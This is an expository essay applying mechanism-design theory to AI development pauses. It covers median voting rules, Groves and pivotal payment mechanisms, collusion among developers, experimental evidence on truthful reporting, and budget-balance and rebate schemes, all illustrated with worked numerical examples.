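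The median rule uses only one number from each developer. It takes no account of how much a developer would lose from a hold, so the outcome need not be efficient. It also ignores how far the extreme reports are from the middle. If the most cautious developer finds alarming evidence and raises its ideal hold from 12 months to 60, the chosen hold stays at 3 months. Views on how long to slow AI development do differ this widely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, while *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

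A regulator can shift the median by adding its own votes, provided it fixes them before seeing any reports. With fixed votes at 6 and 9, the list becomes 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and the median rises to 6. The resulting length would also be 6 if one developer wanted the longest possible hold and the other two wanted none, and it would be 9 if two wanted the longest and one wanted none. Developers still have no reason to lie, because the regulator's votes don't depend on theirs.

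*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) proves that these are essentially the only possibilities. If a rule for *n* developers is strategy-proof, treats them all alike, and never picks a length when they would all prefer another, it must pick the median of their *n* ideal lengths and *n* − 1 fixed votes. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that this holds for any set of allowed lengths, and that a regulator willing to overrule unanimous developers can use *n* + 1 fixed votes.

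A regulator with no strong view about the right length could space its votes evenly. If the longest hold allowed is 12 months, it would vote for 4 and 8. The resulting hold is 4 months, which is closer than the plain median to the average of 5. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* finds that when ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, even spacing gives the highest expected welfare of any strategy-proof rule, on at least one standard measure.

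### Honest votes for an unsafe rule

The median rule can produce a dangerous result even when all the developers vote honestly, because the people an accident would harm don't have a vote. If all three developers want no hold, there will be no hold. Adding fixed votes at 6 and 9 doesn't prevent this, since the median of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 9 is 0. Moulin's efficiency condition covers only the developers' preferences, so any rule that satisfies it must choose no hold when they all want none.

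To guarantee a minimum, the regulator needs all four fixed votes (*n* + 1). If the longest hold allowed is 24 months and the regulator puts two votes at 6 months and two at 24, the result is the median of the developers' own votes or 6 months, whichever is longer.

| Developers' ideal lengths | Plain median | Fixed votes at 6 and 9 | Fixed votes at 6, 6, 24 and 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 3, 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
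| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 12, 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

All three rules are strategy-proof, but only the last has a floor. The votes at 6 and 9 months shorten the hold when most developers are cautious. The regulator has to work out for itself that the floor should be 6 months, because the developers' reports contain no information about what the public would want.

Strategy-proofness also does not limit who gets to vote. If the developer that wants no hold can register two subsidiaries as separate developers, the ideals become 0, 0, 0, 3 and 12, and the plain median falls from 3 to 0.

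### Rules with both a length and a scope

Preferences may not be single-peaked even when the only question is how long a hold should last. A developer might think a three-month hold is the worst of all, because it would disrupt a training schedule without giving anyone enough time to make systems safer. Elkind and colleagues report that if every developer has a worst length and is happier the further the hold is from it, a strategy-proof rule can choose between only two options, the shortest and longest holds in the range.

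A common rule is harder to choose when it has a second dimension, and most real rules have a scope as well as a length. Amodei's waiting period covers only a company's use of its newest model for AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that this rule would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. A developer that wanted a particular total delay would presumably choose a shorter wait if the rule also restricted work with older models.

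Economists call a developer's preferences separable if its ideal length doesn't depend on the scope, and vice versa. If every developer's preferences were separable, the regulator could take the median length and the median scope separately, and honest reporting would still be a dominant strategy. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) traces this line of research to a 1983 paper by Border and Jordan. According to *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that in two dimensions, separate medians (with or without fixed votes) are the only strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike and respond continuously to reports.

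Taking the median position on each issue separately can produce a rule with no restrictions, even when every developer wants some restriction. Suppose one developer wants to restrict only training runs, another only automated research, and a third only public releases. Each restriction has one supporter and two opponents, so the median position on each issue is not to restrict.

When preferences are not separable, honest voting is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the hold can last 3 or 12 months, and can cover either the largest training runs (narrow) or all AI research (wide). One developer ranks 12 months narrow first, then 3 months wide, then 3 months narrow, then 12 months wide. Its two rivals both vote for a wide hold but disagree about the length, so its vote decides the length. If it votes honestly for 12 months, it gets the outcome it likes least, so it should vote for 3. But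 if both rivals had voted for a narrow hold, it should have voted for 12. Border and Jordan proved that for a standard family of preferences that allows such interactions between issues, any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous agreement is dictatorial.

Averaging can work in some settings with several dimensions, but it can be inefficient. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, study participants who each want the outcome to lie as far as possible in some direction. Suppose two developers are choosing a point in a disk of radius 1, and one wants to go as far east as possible and the other as far north. Averaging their favorite points is strategy-proof, because each favorite is already at the edge and neither developer can report a more extreme one. But the average takes each developer only 0.5 in its preferred direction, while the point on the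 edge midway between their favorites would take each of them 0.71. Chen and Wang prove that a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial if it always chooses a point on the edge and respects unanimous agreement.

A regulator can avoid all of these problems by setting a limit without asking anyone. Such a constant rule is trivially strategy-proof, but it cannot use what developers know. For example, a six-month hold stays the same whether developers have privately found that their systems are harmless or that the systems need two years of work. A constant rule may still be the regulator's best choice if developers consistently want less caution than the regulator does.

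## Payments that make honest reports a dominant strategy

A constant rule doesn't depend on what developers know, and the median rule doesn't depend on how much each of them stands to gain or lose. A regulator that can collect and pay out money can use both kinds of information and still make honest reporting a dominant strategy.

Suppose three developers are considering a joint hold, a six-month stop on all their large training runs. Developer A wants time to finish its safety work, so the hold is worth +60 to A. It is worth −20 to B and −30 to C. The total is +10, so the hold is efficient if only the developers count. But each developer's value is known only to itself. If the regulator asked for the values and added them up, B could stop the hold by reporting −100, and A could reverse that by reporting +200.

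### The Groves mechanism

The economist Theodore Groves published a solution in 1973. Baliga and Maskin (2002), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, explain it using communities that share the cost of reducing pollution, but the steps are the same for a hold:

1. Each developer reports how much every option is worth to it.
2. The regulator picks the option with the highest reported total.
3. The regulator pays each developer the sum of what the *other* developers reported for that option. If the sum is negative, the developer pays the regulator.
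4. The regulator adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

If developer *j* reports a value of *wⱼ(d)* for option *d*, developer *i* receives

*tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d) + hᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is the amount in step 4. Its payoff is its true value plus this transfer:

*vᵢ(d) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d) + hᵢ*

Developer *i* cannot change *hᵢ*, so it wants the regulator to pick the option that maximizes the rest of this expression. The regulator picks the option that maximizes *wᵢ(d) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d)*. If *i* reports honestly, *wᵢ* equals *vᵢ* and the regulator maximizes what *i* wants maximized, so a false report cannot lead to a better option for *i*. This holds whether or not the other developers are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

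If every *hᵢ* is zero, the joint hold goes ahead, A pays 50, B receives 30 and C receives 40. Each developer ends up with 10, the total value of the hold, so all three want the regulator to make the efficient decision. The regulator has to put in 20 of its own money.

The proof relies on private values. If B had evidence about risk that changed what the hold was worth to A, A could not work out its own value without knowing whether B's report was true.

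### Paying only for a changed decision

The regulator can avoid subsidizing anyone by choosing a different *hᵢ*. In the pivotal mechanism, it subtracts the highest total that the others could have had without *i*, according to their reports. A developer then pays only if its report changes the decision, and the payment equals the others' total reported loss from that change.

Without A, the other two reports total −50 and the hold would not happen. A's report changes the decision at a cost of 50 to B and C, so A pays 50 and has a net gain of 10. Without B, the total would be +30 and the hold would go ahead anyway, so B pays nothing. The same is true of C. (B and C still bear their losses from the hold, because the regulator keeps the 50.)

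| Reports by A, B and C | Hold? | Payments by A, B and C | Payoffs to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +60, −20, −30 (all honest) | Yes | 50, 0, 0 | +10, −20, −30 |
| +40, −20, −30 (A understates) | No | 0, 10, 20 | 0, −10, −20 |
| +60, −100, −30 (B exaggerates) | No | 0, 30, 0 | 0, −30, 0 |
| +60, −100, −100 (B and C exaggerate) | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

B can block the hold on its own by reporting −100, but it must then pay 30, the hold's total value to the others, to avoid a loss of 20.

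In effect, the reports of B and C set a price of 50 for the hold, and A decides whether to pay it. A gets the hold for 50 if it reports more than 50 and does not get it if it reports less. A cannot lower the price, because the price does not depend on A's own report.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) treats this auction as the pivotal mechanism applied to the sale of a single object. The winner deprives the runner-up of the object, so it pays what the runner-up said the object was worth.

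The same method works with more than two options. Suppose the developers that ranked licensing (L), liability (T) and a pause (P) attach these values to them:

| | L | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Developer 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Developer 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 20 |

The regulator picks T. Without developer 1, it would have picked P, which is worth 20 to the other two developers, compared with 15 for T. Developer 1 therefore pays the difference of 5 and has a net gain of 3. By the same calculation, developer 2 pays 7 and developer 3 pays nothing. With these payments, developer 1 can ignore what developer 2 is likely to do, whereas its best vote depended on developer 2's when they voted without payments.

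The mechanism protects the public only if the regulator counts the public's interests. Green and Laffont (1977) mention in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that a government can enter the cost of a project as the report of an artificial participant. A regulator could represent the public in the same way, using a value it fixes before seeing any reports. If it enters +40 for the public, A pays only 10 for the hold, because the total without A would be −10. If it enters +60, the hold would go ahead even without A, and nobody would pay.

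### Taxing each developer for harm and for others' costs

The regulator often wants each developer to choose its own level of caution, and the right level differs between developers. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, study this problem for firms that pollute. In their model, the regulator can measure every firm's emissions and knows how much damage any combination of emissions would do, but only the firm knows its own costs.

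Each firm reports its costs, and the regulator calculates the emission levels that would minimize the sum of damage and costs. It then charges firm *i* a tax of

*Tᵢ = D(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ C(x̂ⱼ, θⱼ′) + Aᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is firm *i*'s actual emissions, *x̂ⱼ* is the emissions level the regulator calculated for firm *j*, and *x̂₋ᵢ* is those levels for all firms except *i*. *D* is the total damage, *C(x̂ⱼ, θⱼ′)* is firm *j*'s cost according to its own report, and *Aᵢ* depends only on the other firms' reports.

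The tax makes firm *i* bear all the damage and every other firm's costs, in addition to its own. The firm therefore wants to minimize the same total as the regulator, so its dominant strategy is to report honestly and then emit the amount the regulator calculated. Because the tax depends on actual emissions, a firm also gains nothing by reporting honestly and then emitting a different amount.

The scheme also applies to the private costs of AI safety. Suppose two developers can each run basic or thorough tests before a release. The regulator expects public harm of 100 if neither tests thoroughly, 50 if one does and 20 if both do. Thorough tests cost developer 1 an extra 25 and developer 2 an extra 40.

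| Who tests thoroughly | Expected harm | Extra testing costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer 1 only | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Developer 2 only | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 65 | 85 |

The best plan is for only developer 1 to test thoroughly. A regulator that did not know the costs could not identify this plan, and a uniform rule would require both developers to test thoroughly or neither to.

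When *Aᵢ* is zero, developer 1 pays a tax of 50 and spends 25 on tests, for a total of 75. If it claimed the tests would cost it 60, the regulator would assign them to developer 2. Developer 1 would then pay 50 for the harm and 40 for developer 2's costs, for a total of 90. If it reported honestly but skipped the tests, its tax would be 100.

These taxes are much larger than they need to be. The regulator can reduce each developer's tax by the lowest amount that tax could have been if the developer's own tests were free. This deduction is 50 for developer 1 and 45 for developer 2, and neither developer can affect its own. Developer 1 then owes nothing. It would owe at least 40 if it did not test, so it prefers to spend 25 on tests. Developer 2 owes 30, the harm that its thorough tests would have prevented, and would rather pay that than spend 40 on them.

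The scheme requires the regulator to observe how thoroughly each developer tests and to put a price on the expected harm. Pricing the harm is presumably much harder for AI than for a familiar pollutant. If the regulator's estimates of harm were ten times too low, it would conclude that nobody should test thoroughly, and honest reports about testing costs would not correct the mistake. Developers also have to be able to pay the tax, a limit the scheme shares with fines.

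Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a regulator that cannot collect reports. It can still tax each firm based on expected damage and costs, which it calculates from publicly known probabilities for the firms' cost types. The result is generally worse than with reports, but the loss is negligible when there are many similar firms, because the overall pattern of costs is then predictable. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the regulator would lose more by doing without reports.

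Payments cannot make every rule truthful. Suppose a regulator believes that testing is most expensive for the developers with the most dangerous systems, and wants thorough tests only from developers with high testing costs. A developer whose tests cost 40 will report that cost honestly only if testing earns it at least 40 more than not testing. But a developer whose tests cost 25 would then claim high costs too, and profit by at least 15. Dasgupta and colleagues derive a general condition which implies that payments can make a rule truthful only if it does not demand more caution from a firm as caution becomes more expensive for that firm.

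### Why there is no other efficient scheme

A regulator that dislikes these payments may have to give up either efficiency or strategy-proofness. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, prove that the Groves mechanisms are the only schemes with both properties when participants can have a very wide range of possible values. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, shows that the result still holds when the regulator can rule out many of those values.

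The joint hold shows why. Keep the reports of B and C fixed at −20 and −30:

1. If two reports by A lead to the same decision, they must also lead to the same payment. Otherwise A would always submit the cheaper one.
2. A therefore faces one payment if the hold goes ahead and another if it does not. Let *p* be the difference. A wants the hold if its value is above *p*.
3. Efficiency requires the hold if A's value is above 50 and rules it out if A's value is below 50. If A's value could be any number around 50, *p* has to be exactly 50, as it is in every Groves mechanism.

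The argument fails if there are gaps between the possible values. If the regulator knew that the hold was worth either 20 or 60 to A, any price between the two would work, and it could charge A only 30. Holmström's condition rules out such gaps by requiring that any possible set of values can change smoothly into any other without passing through an impossible one. The condition holds, for example, if every weighted average of two possible sets of values is also possible. Holmström concludes that, for practical purposes, a designer who wants honesty to be dominant "has to be content with Groves' scheme".

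The regulator can still choose *hᵢ* to raise or lower what each developer pays overall. But it cannot change how much more a developer pays under one decision than under another unless it accepts some inefficient decisions.

### Developers that exaggerate together

Dominance protects the regulator against developers that lie independently, but two developers can defeat the pivotal mechanism by colluding. If B and C both report −100, the total is −140 and the hold fails. Neither pays, because the hold would also have failed without B's report (60 − 100 = −40) or without C's. B avoids a loss of 20 and C a loss of 30, while A loses a hold worth 60 to it.

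B and C need to coordinate, since either would pay heavily for exaggerating alone. But once they have agreed, neither has a reason to break the agreement. If C reports −100, B would gain nothing by reporting honestly, and doing so would leave C owing 40.

Smaller lies also work. If B and C each report −50, the hold fails and each pays 10, which leaves B better off by 10 and C by 20. A regulator therefore could not solve the problem by rejecting implausibly large figures.

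Groves mechanisms that pay subsidies are even more vulnerable to collusion. Green and Laffont point out that any two participants can gain a lot by both reporting a huge, false value for the project. In the version of the joint hold where every *hᵢ* is zero, A and B could each report +1,000, and the regulator would owe them 970 each.

A developer may not need a partner if it can register a subsidiary as a separate developer. If B and its subsidiary both report −100, B can block the hold without paying anything while C reports honestly. The regulator therefore has to know who controls each participant before it can rely on the reports.

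With many participants, a regulator could ask only a random sample for reports, and Green and Laffont suggest that potential colluders would then have more trouble finding each other. But sampling helps little when there are three developers that already know each other. The median rule, by contrast, resists manipulation by groups as well as by individuals.

### Honesty in the laboratory

Even without collusion, a dominant strategy is useful to the regulator only if participants recognize it. Experimenters can test whether people do by assigning each subject a value and paying them based on that value. Because the experimenters know the assigned value, they know what an honest report would be.

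In a 1987 experiment, Kagel, Harstad and Levin had some subjects bid in sealed second-price auctions and others in ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. In theory the two formats are equivalent, and the final price should equal the second-highest value. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) reports that it did in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones, and that the sealed prices were still far from the prediction after each subject had played 30 rounds.

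The typical mistake in the sealed auctions was to bid too much. Someone who values the object at $40 might bid $50 to improve their chance of winning. But the higher bid changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and winning then costs more than the object is worth to them. In an ascending auction, the bidder only has to notice when the price passes $40.

Honest reporting also failed in a series of simple tests of the pivotal mechanism. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) found that it failed even more badly than they had expected from earlier research on related mechanisms, and they could not explain why.

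Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offer one explanation, based on their experiment with a yes-or-no decision on a public project. In any particular situation, some false reports do exactly as well as the honest one, so subjects find it hard to see that honesty is the only dominant strategy. In the joint hold, for example, A gets the same result from every report above 50, and B gets the same result from every report of a loss below 30. Developers that exaggerated slightly would usually see no harm from it, so they could learn little from experience. But the total value of the hold is only +10, so the regulator would make the wrong decision if B and C each overstated their losses by 6.

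The mechanism may still produce better decisions than a simpler one. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2018) compares it with voluntary contributions in an experiment where subjects knew each other's payoffs. The pivotal mechanism was better at choosing the right projects, but voluntary contributions did better on overall efficiency, which also accounts for payments that leave the group, and on keeping people from ending up worse off for taking part.

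### Bad equilibria and what rivals know

Participants who understand the rules can also reach the wrong result. When B and C both report −100 and A is honest, no developer can gain by changing its report alone, so this is an equilibrium even though honesty is dominant. Secure implementation is a stricter standard that requires every equilibrium to produce the intended outcome. Cason and colleagues studied it experimentally in 2006, and *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) cites their work as evidence that participants play dominant strategies much more often in some strategy-proof mechanisms than in others.

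Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, argue that secure implementation is too strict because some bad equilibria are implausible. They consider only equilibria that people could approach while making mistakes, if they choose reports with higher payoffs more often. Under this standard, asking for direct reports produces the intended outcomes for all shared beliefs if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, meaning that any lie that changes the outcome can hurt the liar. The median rule meets this condition, but the second-price auction does not.

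The pivotal mechanism is bossy too. Suppose B knows the others' values and reports −29 instead of −20. The hold still goes ahead and B still pays nothing, but A's payment rises from 50 to 59. B might do this to weaken a competitor.

The lie is much riskier if B is unsure how much A values the hold. If the hold were worth only 55 to A, B's report of −29 would block it, and B would pay 25 to avoid a loss of 20. Uncertainty about rivals can therefore encourage honesty. Velez and Brown cite a consistent result from an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, in which a second-price auction performed better when bidders had incomplete information about each other's values. AI developers that follow each other closely may know too much about their rivals for this to help.

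### Making honesty obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) proposes a test for whether people will recognize a dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever a participant first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing. In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the object at $40 gets zero by quitting at $30 and cannot get less than zero by staying in until the price reaches $40. The sealed second-price auction fails the test because an honest bid can lose, while a higher bid might win at a low price.

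One of Li's experiments had four players and four prizes. When players took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, which makes the best choice obvious, 93% of games ended in the outcome that dominant strategies would produce. When players submitted ranked lists and a computer used them to choose for each player in turn, only 64% did. Some economists think loss aversion, rather than confusion, may explain the difference.

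A regulator cannot make the pivotal mechanism for the joint hold obviously strategy-proof, however it collects the reports. Li proves that in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can deviate together in a way that benefits every member. If a group could, then for the first member to deviate, at least one possible result of deviating would beat at least one possible result of honesty, so honesty would not be obviously dominant. The pivotal mechanism allows such a joint deviation if losses of 100 are possible, because B and C both gain by reporting −100.

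Better presentation might still help. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auction experiment and added a version in which subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the winner. According to Zhang, the added version removed about half the difference in accuracy between the sealed and ascending auctions, even though it did not change the rules or make honesty obviously dominant. Letting subjects bid as the price rose removed another 12% of the difference, which was not statistically significant, and letting them see when rivals dropped out removed almost 40%.

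Zhang's explanation is that the clock draws attention to the comparison between one bid and the next. A regulator could try this with A by asking whether it would pay 10 for the hold, then 20, then 30, while keeping B's and C's reports sealed. But the subjects may instead have learned from the results of their earlier bids, which developers that decide on a hold only once could not do. Explanations alone may not be enough either, since Zhang notes that an alternative description of the second-price auction, designed to make its incentives clearer, did not change how people bid.

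### From students to well-advised firms

People make these mistakes even when the stakes are higher than in laboratory experiments, where subjects are often students who play for modest sums and have no advisers. Li (2024) reports that 17% of applicants in the system that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs said they had not ranked the jobs honestly, although honesty is almost always best and the organizers prominently advise it. Some students in Israel and Hungary ranked a degree program without a scholarship above the same program with a scholarship worth thousands of euros. The Israeli organizers had given a public lecture to show that honesty was best.

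Companies can do more than students to avoid such errors. Telecommunications firms, for example, have hired game theorists to advise them in spectrum auctions. A frontier developer deciding whether to report a loss of 20 or 100 could afford similar advice, and its advisers would know the proof that honesty is dominant. Results from students therefore probably overstate how often developers would misunderstand the rules.

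But the same advisers would know that B and C can block the hold without paying anything if they exaggerate together. They could also estimate rivals' values and work out which lies were safe. Experiments on confused individuals are weak evidence of how often well-advised companies would do this.

Even with advisers, a developer must trust the regulator to add up the reports correctly and charge the stated amount, and the developer cannot check this if the other reports are secret. Past assurances have sometimes been wrong. The organizers of the medical match once wrongly told applicants that honesty was in their interest, and Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

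The US Federal Communications Commission reduced the need for trust in an auction, completed in 2017, that bought back broadcasting rights from television stations. It made each station a series of falling offers, and the station's best strategy was to quit once the offer fell below what its rights were worth to it. Most bidders could not have checked whether the complicated software that decided which stations could share channels was working properly, but they did not need to, because the same strategy was best whatever the software did.

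A developer's report may also have consequences outside the mechanism. If investors learned that A would pay up to 60 for a six-month hold, they might conclude that A had fallen behind. If B reported a loss of only 20, a regulator might expect it to accept a longer hold next time. Either developer might therefore do better by lying, because the proof that honesty is dominant assumes that developers care only about the decision and the payment.

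## Why the payments do not balance and where the difference can go

When the joint hold goes ahead under the pivotal mechanism, A pays 50 and none of the developers receives it. The hold is worth 10 to the three developers together, so they end up 40 worse off in total than if nobody had proposed it. A regulator would want to give the money back.

In general, it can't. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that if participants might attach any values to the options, no mechanism is strategy-proof, efficient and budget-balanced, as Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, explain. (Balance is possible if honesty only has to be an equilibrium under shared beliefs, as Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, notes.)

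### A proof for two developers

Suppose a hold is worth *a* to developer 1 and *b* to developer 2. The efficient rule is to hold if *a + b* is positive, so the greatest total value is *V(a, b) = max(0, a + b)*.

1. Only Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof here. They pay each developer the other's value from the decision, plus an amount that its own report cannot affect.
2. The two transfers therefore add up to *V(a, b) + h₁(b) + h₂(a)*.
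3. If they always sum to zero, *V(a, b)* must equal *−h₂(a) − h₁(b)*, which is a function of *a* alone plus a function of *b* alone.

*V* does not split up in this way. Let each value be either 1 or −1:

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *a* = −1 | 0 | 0 |

If *V* were a function of *a* plus a function of *b*, both diagonals would have the same sum, because each sum would include both values of each function. But one diagonal sums to 2 and the other to 0.

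The first step requires a continuous range of possible values that includes 1 and −1, because Holmström's uniqueness result doesn't cover ranges with gaps. If 1 and −1 were the only possible values, the developers could agree to hold only when both wanted to, with no payments. That rule would be efficient and balanced, and neither developer would gain by lying.

A similar test works for three developers. Suppose the joint hold could be worth 60 or 50 to A, −20 or −30 to B, and −30 or −40 to C. Of the eight combinations, only 60, −20 and −30 gives a positive total, so *V* is 10 there and 0 everywhere else. The test adds up *V* over all eight combinations, with a minus sign whenever an odd number of developers have their lower value. If the payments balanced, every *hᵢ* would cancel out of this sum, because it is the same whichever value developer *i* has. The sum would then be zero, but it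 is 10.

### How general the failure is

*On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980) shows that in a broad class of settings, strategy-proof mechanisms fall short of the best outcome "virtually everywhere". *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extends this to settings that include exchange economies. The later result covers mechanisms that respond continuously to reports, and it applies unless the participants divide into groups with no possible conflict between them, which competing AI developers presumably do not.

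The payments fail to balance in fewer cases when the decision is yes-or-no rather than continuous. For example, if all three developers wanted the hold, no single developer's report would change the decision, so the pivotal mechanism would collect nothing.

Payments can also balance for some decisions about how much to do. Suppose a developer whose ideal hold lasts *θ* months values a hold of *K* months at *θK − K²/2*, so that its loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The efficient length is then the average of the ideals, and the greatest total value for *n* developers is *(θ₁ + … + θₙ)²/2n*. When the square is expanded, each term involves at most two developers. With three developers, every term leaves out at least one, and the regulator can include the term in that developer's *hᵢ*. With only two, the term *θ₁θ₂* involves both, so the payments cannot balance.

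When three developers' ideal holds are 0, 3 and 12 months, the hold lasts 5 months. In one balanced scheme, the developer that wants 12 months pays 11.5, the one that wants 3 receives 11, and the one that wants none receives 0.5. If the developer that wants 12 months claimed to want 33, it would get its 12 months but pay 109.5, and its payoff would fall from 36 to −37.5.

To balance the payments, the regulator has to know the shape of the developers' losses in advance. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) derive an exact condition for balance and find that several families of values other than the quadratic fail it. They conjecture that the quadratic family is the only nontrivial one that satisfies it.

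### Why B and C can't have A's money

If the regulator split A's 50 equally between B and C, which lose from the hold, B could raise its income by exaggerating its loss, because A's payment is the sum of the losses B and C report. If B reports −29 instead of −20, the hold still goes ahead, A pays 59 and B receives 29.5 instead of 25. Reimbursing each developer for its reported loss would be worse, because B would then gain the full 9 it added to its report.

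A fixed payment of 25 each would keep B and C honest, since neither could affect it. But the regulator would owe them a total of 50 even when it had collected less. If the hold were worth only 40 to A, the hold would not happen, B and C would pay 10 and 20, and the regulator would collect 30, leaving it 20 short.

### Keeping the money or destroying it

A government can put the 50 in its treasury. The treasury is then the residual claimant, the party that keeps any surplus and covers any deficit. The incentives and the decision stay the same, and the public gains whatever A pays. But the agency that adds up the reports should not keep the money, since it could collect more from A by overstating what B and C reported.

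Not every group has a natural residual claimant. In *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues give the example of roommates deciding who can use the living room for a party. Rival states are in a similar position. They might agree to spend the surplus on joint safety research, but the money has to go to someone whose gain is worth nothing to any participant. If B expected 20 cents of benefit from every dollar spent on the research, it would gain 1.8 by raising A's payment from 50 to 59.

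They could destroy the money instead. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* suggests this for groups without a trusted center, provided that no member can block the outcome alone and the others can enforce it together. But destroying 50 to secure a hold worth 10 would leave the developers 40 worse off in total than a majority vote, in which B and C would block the hold.

They would also have a shared reason to cheat. If B and C both reported losses of zero, the hold would go ahead without A paying anything, and A could then privately pay B 22 and C 33. All three would be better off, at the expense of the treasury if there was one. For smoothly varying decisions, Laffont and Maskin prove that participants cannot all gain by manipulating an efficient, strategy-proof scheme together only if its payments balance.

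### Rebates

A rebate does not change a developer's incentive to report honestly if the developer can't influence its size. Cavallo's rule uses the other participants' reports to calculate the smallest surplus that could result from any report the developer might make, and pays the developer an equal share of that amount. The total paid out can never exceed the actual surplus. Martin Bailey had proposed a similar rule in 1997, and the two rules give the same rebates when there is only one item to allocate.

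Suppose a regulator is selling one permit for a very large training run, and four developers value it at 10, 8, 5 and 2. The highest bidder wins and pays 8. Each developer then gets back a quarter of the second-highest bid among the other three:

| Bid | Second-highest bid among the others | Rebate | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
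| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The rebates total 6.5, so 1.5 is left over. With *n* bidders, the remainder is 2/*n* times the gap between the second and third bids. In this example, it would be zero if the third bid were also 8, and 4 if the third bid were zero.

Other rebates do better in the worst case. According to Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, Hervé Moulin and the team of Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer derived the best ones at about the same time. For a single item, these guarantee that bidders get back at least *1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)* of the revenue:

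| Bidders | Share returned by Bailey–Cavallo in the worst case | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |

(Moulin compares the remainder with the permit's value instead of the revenue. Revenue never exceeds that value, so with four bidders the remainder is at most 43% of either.)

With four bidders, the rule with the best guarantee pays each developer two sevenths of the second-highest bid among the others, minus one seventh of the third-highest. For the bids above, it returns 5.9, less than Bailey–Cavallo. But if the bids were 10, 8, 0 and 0, it would return 4.6 and Bailey–Cavallo would return 4. Cavallo's claim that no comparable rule could ever return more is therefore wrong.

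Rebates work less well for the joint hold. If B had reported +40, the hold would have gone ahead even without A, and nobody would have paid anything. The reports of A and C alone therefore don't guarantee a surplus, so Cavallo's rule gives B nothing. It gives A and C nothing either. Naroditskiy and colleagues note that the rule never returns anything in their model of yes-or-no public projects.

A better rule exists for three participants, but it requires limits on their possible losses and gains. If the regulator knows that no developer could lose more than 30 from the hold or gain more than 60, this rule gives 15 of A's 40 to B and 10 to C. The developers together lose the remaining 15, compared with 40 when there are no rebates.

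### Leaving one developer out

In *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*, Boi Faltings takes a different approach. The regulator picks one participant at random and ignores its report, runs the pivotal mechanism for the rest, and gives the excluded participant whatever they pay. An excluded developer can't affect the result by lying, and the others face the usual incentives. For the joint hold, the possible results are:

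| Developer left out | Hold? | Payment | Payoffs to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | Yes | A pays 30 to B | +30, +10, −30 |
| C | Yes | A pays 20 to C | +40, −20, −10 |

No money leaves the group, but an efficient hold has a one-in-three chance of not happening. The developers' total payoff averages 6.7 instead of the 10 they would get if the regulator knew their values.

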